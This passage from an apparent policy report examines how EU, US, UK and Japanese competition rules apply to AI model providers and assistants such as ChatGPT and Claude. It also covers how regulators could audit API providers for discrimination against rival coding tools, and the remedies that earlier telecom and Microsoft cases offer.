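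Anthropic could therefore cut off every coding tool in Europe without breaching the DMA. A regulator might argue that a model API is a form of cloud computing, which is also an open question under the Data Act. One objection is that a developer who calls Claude is paying more for the model's abilities than for the machines it runs on. The threshold for end users would also be hard to apply, because Anthropic may not know who Cursor's customers are. 45 million people could depend on Claude through other companies' products without appearing in Anthropic's count.

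### Whether ChatGPT is a virtual assistant

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. ChatGPT does this when it finds a hotel through a travel site's plugin, but not when it writes a poem.

ChatGPT almost certainly has enough end users to meet the DMA's threshold, but it may not have enough business users. For assistants, the DMA counts developers who make their services available through the assistant as business users, and OpenAI would need 10,000 of them in the EU.

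ChatGPT might also count as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as one under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on illegal content and other online risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, about three and a half times that law's threshold. The designation requires risk assessments and independent audits but gives competitors no right to access. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, it also covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the conversational part.

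The two laws define search engines in almost the same words, so OpenAI could hardly accept the search engine label to get Google's search data and then reject it to avoid the duties. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function only in late 2024, so it can't meet the three-year test before the end of 2027. The Commission would need a market investigation to act sooner.

OpenAI's obligations would depend on whether ChatGPT is labelled a search engine or a virtual assistant. Article 6(5), the ban on favouring one's own services in rankings, applies to both. Article 6(7) applies only to assistants, and it would require OpenAI to let outside services use, free of charge, the same ChatGPT functions that its own services use. A travel site could benefit a great deal from this, but Cursor would benefit less because neither article regulates the price or speed of the GPT models it buys access to.

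### What the April 2026 review decided

The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April and proposed no change to the law. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission had received more than 450 contributions and that cloud and AI drew the most comment. Some respondents thought strict enforcement of the existing duties would be enough. Others wanted to add generative AI to the DMA's list of services, and a smaller group thought it was too early to regulate AI services at all.

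The Commission's position was closest to the first of these. It kept the list and the designation criteria, but said it would "further assess" whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. It would also consider whether to update gatekeepers' obligations in response to AI. It can update them through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's governments block it. Adding foundation models to the list would take new legislation.

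Two days later, the European Parliament adopted its resolution, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Parliament described AI search and assistant tools as new gateways to information and commerce, and asked the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers were using them to undermine competition. It gave AI Overviews, Gemini, Siri, WhatsApp's AI, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot as examples, all from companies that were already gatekeepers, and didn't mention ChatGPT or Claude among them. It also opposed reopening the law's scope unless enforcement gaps or significant market developments clearly justified it.

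By early December the promised assessment hadn't led to the designation of any assistant.

### The cloud designations

Cloud computing was already on the list, and the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure in November 2025. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, bulut bilişim hizmetlerinde Amazon ve Microsoft'u "eşik bekçisi" olarak belirledi* reports that the Commission designated both on 8 December 2026, making them the first cloud services subject to the DMA.

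Neither service had met the numerical thresholds. Kirkwood explains that organisations buy many cloud contracts, so the number of end users can look small even though three American companies hold more than 65% of the EU market. In its preliminary findings in June, the Commission instead cited lock-in, high switching costs and years of market leadership (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

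This shows that the Commission can get around a misleading user count. But a model provider would have a defence that Amazon lacked. AWS and Azure have led their market for about 20 years, whereas Anthropic's lead in API spending is recent. The Commission would struggle to call that lead entrenched, even if Anthropic's share were higher than Amazon's.

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026) reports that Amazon will appeal and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud. Google is smaller, with 14% of the world market in early 2026 against 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft. But Microsoft's criticism is valid for AI, because Google's cloud sells Claude, a direct rival to Google's own leading model, Gemini, while ICLE doesn't regard Amazon or Microsoft as serious competitors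 in foundation models.

The designations help AI developers with some problems but not others. They bar Amazon from using non-public data from customers' use of AWS to compete with them. But the DMA's definition of ranking doesn't mention cloud services, and Article 6(7) doesn't cover them, so it is unclear whether the law would stop Amazon from giving its own AI models priority for scarce chips. A third investigation, due to finish in May 2027, is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing and whether Article 6(7) could apply to it.

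The Open Markets Institute welcomed the preliminary findings in *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*. However, it had argued in its response to the April review that the duties on self-preferencing, discriminatory terms, bundling and interoperability needed adapting before they could work for cloud providers.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

In the United States, Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act on 10 June 2026. Like the DMA, it would cover only very large platforms. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), a platform would be covered only if its owner had average annual revenue of at least $175 billion and its monthly users equaled at least 34% of Americans over the age of 12, or roughly 100 million people.

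Earlier versions used a market value or annual US sales above $550 billion, so a company with modest revenue could qualify if investors valued it highly, which is no longer possible under the new test. Menlo estimates that all business spending on AI is $177 billion a year, barely above the revenue threshold for a single company, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has nearly enough revenue to qualify. Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft pass the revenue test easily. Whether Meta passes depends on the averaging period. Its revenue was about $135 billion in 2023, $165 billion in 2024 and $201 billion in 2025, which averages $167 billion over three years but $183 billion over the last two.

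The bill would prohibit a covered platform from favouring its own products, limiting rivals' ability to compete on the platform or applying its terms in a discriminatory way, where this would "materially harm competition". It requires no proof of market power, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and more than 30 other groups object to this. However, the harm condition means the prohibition applies less automatically than Article 6(5). The bill also restricts tying and the use of business users' private data to compete with them.

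A platform can cite security as a defence for locking users into default settings. The 2022 version of the bill also had a general defence for conduct reasonably necessary to protect safety, privacy or security, or to maintain the platform's core functions. If the new bill keeps this general defence, Google could use it to justify certifying assistants, but would have to prove that the restrictions were necessary.

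The 2022 definition of an online platform included digital assistants. If that wording survives, Gemini might count as a platform once it has enough users. An API through which developers buy models fits poorly with the definition, which was written for services where people share content, shop or search. The bill would therefore probably leave Anthropic free to treat Cursor as it liked. Replit, which makes a coding tool that depends on other companies' models, endorsed the bill anyway. Replit could still gain better terms from the owners of app stores and operating systems.

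The House Judiciary Committee approved a similar bill by 24 votes to 20 in 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved one in 2022, but neither became law. The Senate committee didn't take up the 2023 version. Grassley now chairs that committee, which improves the chance of a vote, though several Republicans who opposed the 2022 bill are still members. If the current proposal passed, state attorneys general could enforce it alongside the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department.

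### Britain and Japan

The European Commission notes that Britain and Japan have also adopted laws on large platforms. These laws apply to AI assistants mainly through search engines and phones.

Britain's CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it finds substantial and entrenched market power there. It then writes rules for that company. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google this status in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode but not, at that stage, the Gemini assistant. Later that month it gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms. British law has no fixed list of services, so the CMA could in principle designate a model API without new legislation, but it would still have to show that the provider's power was entrenched.

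Japan's smartphone law has applied in full to Apple and Google since December 2025. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, but has no category for foundation models. The law requires equal access to many phone functions, and Apple responded in part by letting iPhone users in Japan open another company's voice assistant with the side button.

### The case for waiting

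ICLE doesn't think AI markets will necessarily develop as search and social networks did. It considers network effects much weaker for AI models, since a user gets little direct benefit from other people using the same one. Training data is also becoming more abundant, and developers can increasingly use smaller or artificial datasets. ICLE argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have grown as they did if Google had been able to carry its dominance over into AI.

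On this view, an early rule might write today's idea of an assistant into law while developers are still working out what assistants should do. It might also bind a company whose power was about to fade, a concern that the changes in Menlo's figures support. Compliance costs can also protect the leading companies that the rules are meant to restrain, as with the security tests discussed earlier.

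This argument relies partly on OpenAI's rise, which is good evidence that Google couldn't keep new model companies out, but isn't evidence that a coding tool can survive losing access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The top three providers still take 95% of API spending. Assistants may also develop stronger network effects than models do. If travel sites build plugins for the assistant with the most users, and users choose the assistant with the most plugins, one company could come to dominate the market.

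ICLE accepts that the DMA's own logic supports extending it to new AI companies, and that waiting too long could let new gatekeepers become entrenched. But it prefers a separate framework designed for AI, and it doesn't say what duties that framework would contain.

### The case for acting early

The Open Markets Institute called the April review a missed opportunity. It wants the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately under the DMA's "virtual assistants" category and to investigate whether foundation models need their own category. It also wants the DMA's duties to cover restrictions on model access, discriminatory API terms and the tying of AI to other services. The DMA would then apply to the Windsurf dispute, if the supplier were large enough to be designated.

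Designation is slow, and a company that loses access to a model may have only days to replace it, which is a good reason to start soon. Windsurf had less than five days to replace its supply of Claude. The cloud investigations took almost 13 months, and the companies then had six more months to comply. At that pace, if the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT in January 2027, OpenAI's duties would begin around August 2028. A new category would take longer. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and its main duties began in March 2024.

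The current rules are also unbalanced. Because of duties on other companies, OpenAI can apply for Google's search data, will be able to use Android's functions on equal terms and reaches WhatsApp users for free. Yet it owes no comparable duty to the developers who build plugins for ChatGPT. That made sense when OpenAI was a challenger in every market, but it makes less sense now that ChatGPT has well over 100 million users in the EU.

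Still, the same delays strengthen ICLE's warning that the rules could bind the wrong company. That risk is smaller for ChatGPT, which has been the best-known assistant for years, than for model APIs, where the leading supplier has changed since 2023. The Commission could reasonably investigate assistants now without trying to predict which company will sell the best model in 2029.

### A minimum size for model providers

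For model APIs, a sector rule with a minimum size would avoid much of the delay and spare small providers. The rule could apply to any company that received more than 5% of spending on model APIs over the previous year. If Menlo's September figures held for a year, it would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because all the other providers together have just 5%. If Muse Spark passed the threshold, Meta would come under the rule without a new investigation, and a provider that fell below it for a year would drop out.

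A threshold this low would justify only modest duties, such as giving notice before a cutoff, stating a reason, and running customers' tools as fast as the provider's own. A permanent duty to supply rivals should still depend on proof of dominance, because Google, with 9% of a market, has little power to ruin a developer who can buy from two larger suppliers. The rule could also exempt a provider that sells no applications and has no stake in a company that does, since it would have no product to favour.

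Regulators would need sales figures from the companies because the private estimates disagree widely. They would also have to decide whether a Claude Code subscription counts as spending on a model, and whether to include models sold through another company's cloud. If the rule left out those sales, a provider near the 5% threshold could stay below it by moving its customers to AWS.

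## Detecting discrimination and enforcing the rules

A duty to run customers' tools as fast as the provider's own achieves little if nobody can tell when a provider breaks it. Windsurf's loss of access to Claude was obvious. But if Anthropic made each of Cursor's requests wait half a second longer than Claude Code's, Cursor would see only that Claude was a little slow, which often happens anyway.

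### Why a breach is hard to see

Delays vary greatly with load. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a heavier load on a server added 48 seconds to the time a model took to return an answer that needed extended reasoning. The average wait before the server scheduled a request rose from 0.1 to 5.8 seconds, but more of the added time came from the model writing its answer more slowly. The server's records showed these delays separately. A customer sees only when an answer starts and finishes, so it can't tell whether the server was full or another customer's request went first.

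Quality may vary too. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that demand peaks during working hours and that a provider under pressure might send some requests to a compressed model. After three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). InfoQ (2025) reports that they looked at first like normal variation. If a provider can miss faults of that size, a customer has little chance of spotting a deliberate 5% slowdown.

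Cursor can measure its own delays but not Claude Code's, and only Anthropic has records of both. Comparing only average delays could also miss a difference in reliability. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that delays at the model host Together AI varied less on dedicated computing capacity than on shared capacity. If Anthropic reserved capacity for Claude Code, Claude Code users could get steadier service than Cursor users, even with the same average delay.

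### An audit of Claude Code and Cursor

An auditor would need to send the same work through the provider's own product and through outside accounts. For Claude Code and Cursor, the audit could go like this:

1. Record the complete requests that Claude Code sends during a few hundred repairs, including its standing instructions. Comparing the two tools' finished repairs instead would confuse Anthropic's service with Cursor's engineering.
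2. Send each request again, at nearly the same moment and in random order, through Claude Code's route, Cursor's account and the account of a customer that doesn't compete with Anthropic, such as a bank. If both outside accounts are slower, Anthropic may be favouring itself. If only Cursor's is slower, Anthropic may be singling out a rival.
3. Keep the model version, settings and location the same, and make sure the provider has cached the text for all of the accounts or none of them.
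4. Record the delay before the first token, the writing speed, the total time and any errors. Test separately how many requests each account can send before it reaches a rate limit.
5. Run the software's tests on each repair without knowing which account produced it.
6. Repeat all this over several weeks, including nights, weekends and the days after a new model comes out.

The provider mustn't be able to recognise the audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. Replayed coding requests look ordinary, but three identical ones arriving together would stand out, so the auditor should change details such as file names. A new account would also stand out, so the audit needs to use Cursor's real one.

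The auditor would need legal protection as well. Anthropic blocked OpenCode for identifying itself as Claude Code, and an auditor replaying Claude Code's requests might have to identify itself the same way. A regulator could order Anthropic to allow the test without telling it when the test would happen or which accounts would be involved.

### How many requests an audit needs

The number depends on how much delays vary and how small a slowdown the auditor wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

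requests per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ slowdown)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown. Suppose answers take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the auditor wants to detect a slowdown of half a second, or 5%. The standard deviation is ten times the slowdown, so each group needs about 1,570 requests (2 × 7.85 × 10²).

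| Slowdown to detect | Requests per group if the standard deviation is half the mean | Requests per group if it equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 390 | 1,570 |
| 5% | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 2.5% | 6,280 | 25,100 |

Sending requests in pairs, one from each account at the same time, reduces these numbers because a busy moment slows both accounts. If the delays within each pair have a correlation of 0.5, 785 pairs are enough to detect the 5% slowdown.

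Testing a model's quality costs far more than testing its delay. At the July 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.8, a delay test using 3,140 replies of 300 tokens each would cost about $24, excluding input charges. For quality, an auditor needs about 6,500 attempted repairs from each model to tell one that repairs 80% of bugs from one that repairs 78%. At $10 per attempt, as in the earlier Cursor example, those 13,000 attempts would cost $130,000.

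The auditor should compare the slowest requests as well as the average delay. If one request in 100 takes an extra 50 seconds, the average rises by only half a second, but a repair that needs 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one long wait. The auditor should also choose its measures in advance, because 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce one false alarm on average even if the provider treated everyone alike.

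If an audit finds a reliable difference, the regulator has grounds to make the provider explain it. The difference doesn't prove a breach, because Cursor, for example, might have bought a cheaper service tier.

### What published audits of model APIs have found

Outside researchers have mostly tested whether an API serves the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from Llama models on 31 services, collected in summer 2024, with answers from the weights Meta had released. The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If a service's answers match those from Meta's weights less closely than answers from a single source match each other, the models or their settings probably differ. The test found that 11 of the 31 services differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than $1.

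Some hosts of an open-weight model may have compressed it to save money, while others may have made mistakes in running it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same open-weight model differed more in speed, maximum text length and error handling than in list price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts gave about 90% more throughput than using DeepSeek's own service. Because independent hosts can differ this much, a gap between two services is weak evidence that anyone intended it.

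A dishonest provider can also defeat simple tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell compressed models' answers from the originals', but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied only a fifth of the answers. Asking a model its name doesn't help, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one.

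More queries can catch partial substitution if some questions reliably give the substitute away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number as:

queries = ln(1 ÷ accepted chance of missing it) ÷ (share of answers substituted × chance that a substituted answer reveals itself)

If a provider substitutes a tenth of its answers and each substituted answer has a 30% chance of showing a detectable sign, an auditor who sends 100 queries has a 95% chance of seeing at least one sign. Answers that were not substituted sometimes show the same signs, so the auditor would need more than one before accusing the provider.

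In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 services for changes every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, which shift when anyone alters the model or the software running it. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services tested. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, supply these probabilities.

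The 2026 method for detecting changes avoids that limit by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model alters which one is more likely. It found lasting changes in eight of 53 services over 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice that the host, Together AI, had replaced the model with another.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. A developer that loses direct access and turns to a reseller may therefore not get the same model, though these results provide little evidence about how Google or Anthropic treats customers.

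These audits compare hosts with one another, or a service with a reference model or its own past behavior. None compares the service Claude Code gets with the service Cursor gets. Monitoring for changes wouldn't reveal a difference between them, because a provider that had always treated Cursor worse would show no change.

### What internal logs can add

A regulator could resolve much of this with Anthropic's own logs. If they record each request's account, priority, model version and waiting time, the regulator can compare all of Claude Code's traffic with all of Cursor's instead of relying on a sample. It could also see whether a program had put rivals' requests in a slower queue.

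But the provider writes those logs, so a regulator needs a way to check them. It could secretly send 1,000 requests through outside accounts, note the times, and look for those requests in the logs. If 30 were missing or had the wrong times, the regulator would have reason to inspect the servers. The law would also have to set how long providers must keep the logs. The logs wouldn't need to include customers' code, since times and priorities are enough to compare delays.

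Secure hardware can prove which model produced an answer. The chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement that identifies the software and weights. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a small model's throughput by less than 3% with 64 requests running at once. The signed statement would be good evidence that the platform hadn't secretly substituted another model, but it wouldn't show whether the platform had delayed the answer, so the regulator would need the queue records too.

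### Complaints and inspections

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, officials look for violations themselves, while in "fire alarm" oversight they rely on the people affected to complain. Writing for Wolters Kluwer, Ribera Martínez prefers the fire alarm for the DMA because rivals can watch a gatekeeper continuously, which costs the Commission less than doing all the monitoring itself.

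Rivals can only detect discrimination with public information, and the final Android decision guarantees less of it than the draft did. Ribera Martínez argues that this turns enforcement into a private discussion between the Commission and Google. Google's six-monthly reports could matter most because a feature that works at launch can get worse later, but they now become public only if the Commission requests it.

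Rivals that are also customers may hesitate to complain for fear of retaliation. A coding tool that relies on Claude, for example, might not want to accuse Anthropic. Small developers may not know they have been treated differently, and competitors have reasons to exaggerate. Keeping complaints confidential would reduce the fear of retaliation, and a trade association could combine several developers' measurements so that Anthropic couldn't tell who had complained.

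Relying on the company's own reports is risky too. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission that it would show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers. A 2011 update left the screen out for about 14 months, and some 15 million users never saw it. The Commission, which had trusted Microsoft's reports that it was complying, fined the company €561 million in 2013. Discrimination in a server's queue would be harder to notice than a screen missing from users' own computers, because nobody outside Anthropic can see the queue.

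Published service terms make both kinds of oversight easier. If Anthropic states publicly that Claude Code and API customers on the same tier share one queue, an auditor can test that promise without arguing about what counts as unreasonable discrimination. The neutrality bill would make providers publish such terms, but Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce it. They suggest the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or another agency, possibly alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits. They doubt that voluntary pledges would work, partly because self-regulation often fails to uncover violations.

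Outside monitoring is cheap enough to run all the time, unlike inspections. A regulator could use monitoring and complaints to decide which providers to investigate, then demand logs only when a difference persists. It should still inspect a few providers at random, because otherwise a provider could avoid scrutiny by keeping customers from gathering enough evidence to complain.

### Fines, orders and internal barriers

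To deter a violation, a fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed what the company gains from breaking the rule. Suppose slowing rivals earns a provider $30 million a year and the regulator would need three years to catch it, for a total gain of $90 million. If the provider has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, any fine below $360 million leaves the slowdown profitable on average. Better detection can substitute for a larger fine, since doubling the chance of getting caught halves the fine needed.

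A fine doesn't restore a rival's access, so a regulator would usually add a conduct order. The order might require a single queue for equivalent requests or a common release date for new models. Compliance is easier to check when the order is precise, but a precise order can go out of date or miss other forms of discrimination. An order about queues, for example, wouldn't stop a provider from giving its own tool a better model.

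An internal barrier would keep customers' traffic data from the people who design the provider's own products by restricting who can open the data and recording everyone who does. Such protections can fail. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own products, but in 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had used such data anyway. In 2022 Amazon gave the European Commission binding commitments not to use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business. Barriers are weakest at the top of a company, where the same executives decide on both the API and the coding tool.

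### Separating models from applications

Structural separation, one of Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies, would bar a company that controls one layer of the AI supply chain from competing in another. This would remove the conflict of interest instead of policing it. Anthropic, for example, could sell Claude to makers of coding tools but couldn't own Claude Code, so it would have no coding tool of its own to favour.

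Separation would make detection much less important, but it has serious drawbacks. A separate coding tool would have to pay the API price for the second check in the earlier example, so it might leave the check out. Training the model and the tool together would also be harder. And separation wouldn't end all favouritism, because the provider could still give better terms to a large customer in return for exclusivity.

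Functional separation is a milder version in which the company keeps both businesses, but its application division has to buy from its model division through the same ordering system and on the same terms as outsiders. Claude Code's engineers would then suffer from a slow or badly documented API just as Cursor's do, and would have a reason to get it fixed. A regulator would still need the margin squeeze test to check the price.

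Ownership separation looks premature for model APIs while the leading provider keeps changing and nobody has measured how much discrimination there is. Functional separation would be a reasonable next step against a provider that repeatedly broke a conduct order.

### The American remedies against Google Search

An American court recently chose conduct rules over separation. After the 2024 ruling that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, the Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused on 2 September 2025 and also declined to ban payments for default positions. Instead, he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. More detailed terms in December limited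 default deals for search and AI apps to one year and set up a technical committee to help monitor Google for the six years of the order.

The remedies cover Gemini even though the original case was about search. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from using the same kind of contracts to extend its dominance to generative AI. An AI company that competes in search can also apply for Google's data. But the order doesn't require Google to treat developers who buy Gemini through its API as well as it treats its own applications, and it doesn't open Android's functions to rival assistants.

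Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February, leaving the federal appeals court in Washington to decide whether the remedies went too far or not far enough. The original lawsuit dates from October 2020, almost five years before Mehta decided on remedies. A coding tool's developer couldn't wait that long for equal service. Scott Morton considers the American and European efforts to restore competition in search largely unsuccessful, though the 2025 order is too recent to test that view.

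### What earlier access rules achieved

Telephone networks provide the longest record. The 1984 breakup of AT&T in the United States separated its long-distance business from the local networks that rivals also needed. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to a little over half by the mid-1990s. Equal-access rules for rival long-distance companies took effect over the same period, so the decline wasn't due to separation alone.

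A 1996 law then made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. The competitors' share of American telephone lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to more than 18% five years later. But many of them never became independent of the incumbent. They resold complete lines leased from it, and they lost market share after regulators phased out the cheapest form of leasing.

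Britain tried functional separation in 2006, when BT put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to supply BT's own retail business and its rivals with key products on the same terms and through the same systems. The number of lines that rivals served with their own broadband equipment grew from under 250,000 at the end of 2005 to more than 5 million three years later. Regulators had also cut the price of access shortly before the separation, which probably explains part of the growth. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found in 2015 that this kind of entry had little effect on how many British households got broadband but increased its speed.

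The evidence on investment is less favourable. In 2012 Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller examined more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries and found that access regulation reduced investment by individual companies and across the industry. They studied networks whose costs take decades to recover. A model may be out of date within a year, so its maker has less time to recover the cost but also less to lose from a duty that begins after launch.

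A technical duty can take years to enforce, as Microsoft's case shows. In 2004 the Commission ordered it to give rivals the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft disputed the details and the price until October 2007, and the Commission imposed over €1 billion in further fines for the delay, which a court later reduced slightly. In December 2007 the developers of Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's server software, got the documentation for a single payment of €10,000. They used it to build a real competitor that could take over one of the central jobs of a Windows server, but they didn't release that version until 2012, eight years after the order.

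The same 2004 decision required Microsoft to offer Windows without its media player. Microsoft complied, but almost nothing changed for its rivals. The company could charge the same price for both versions, and the version without the player made up about 0.005% of European sales of Windows XP.

The DMA's results so far are encouraging but limited. In its April 2026 review, the European Commission reported that more than 40 companies had used the law's data access rules in their products and that use of smaller browsers had surged after choice screens appeared. New messaging services can also connect to WhatsApp and Messenger. By then the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches, of which two had led to fines and one had ended after Apple changed its practices. The other four were still open two years after the main duties began. The Commission was judging its own law, and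 a count of new products doesn't show how many people use them or whether prices have fallen.
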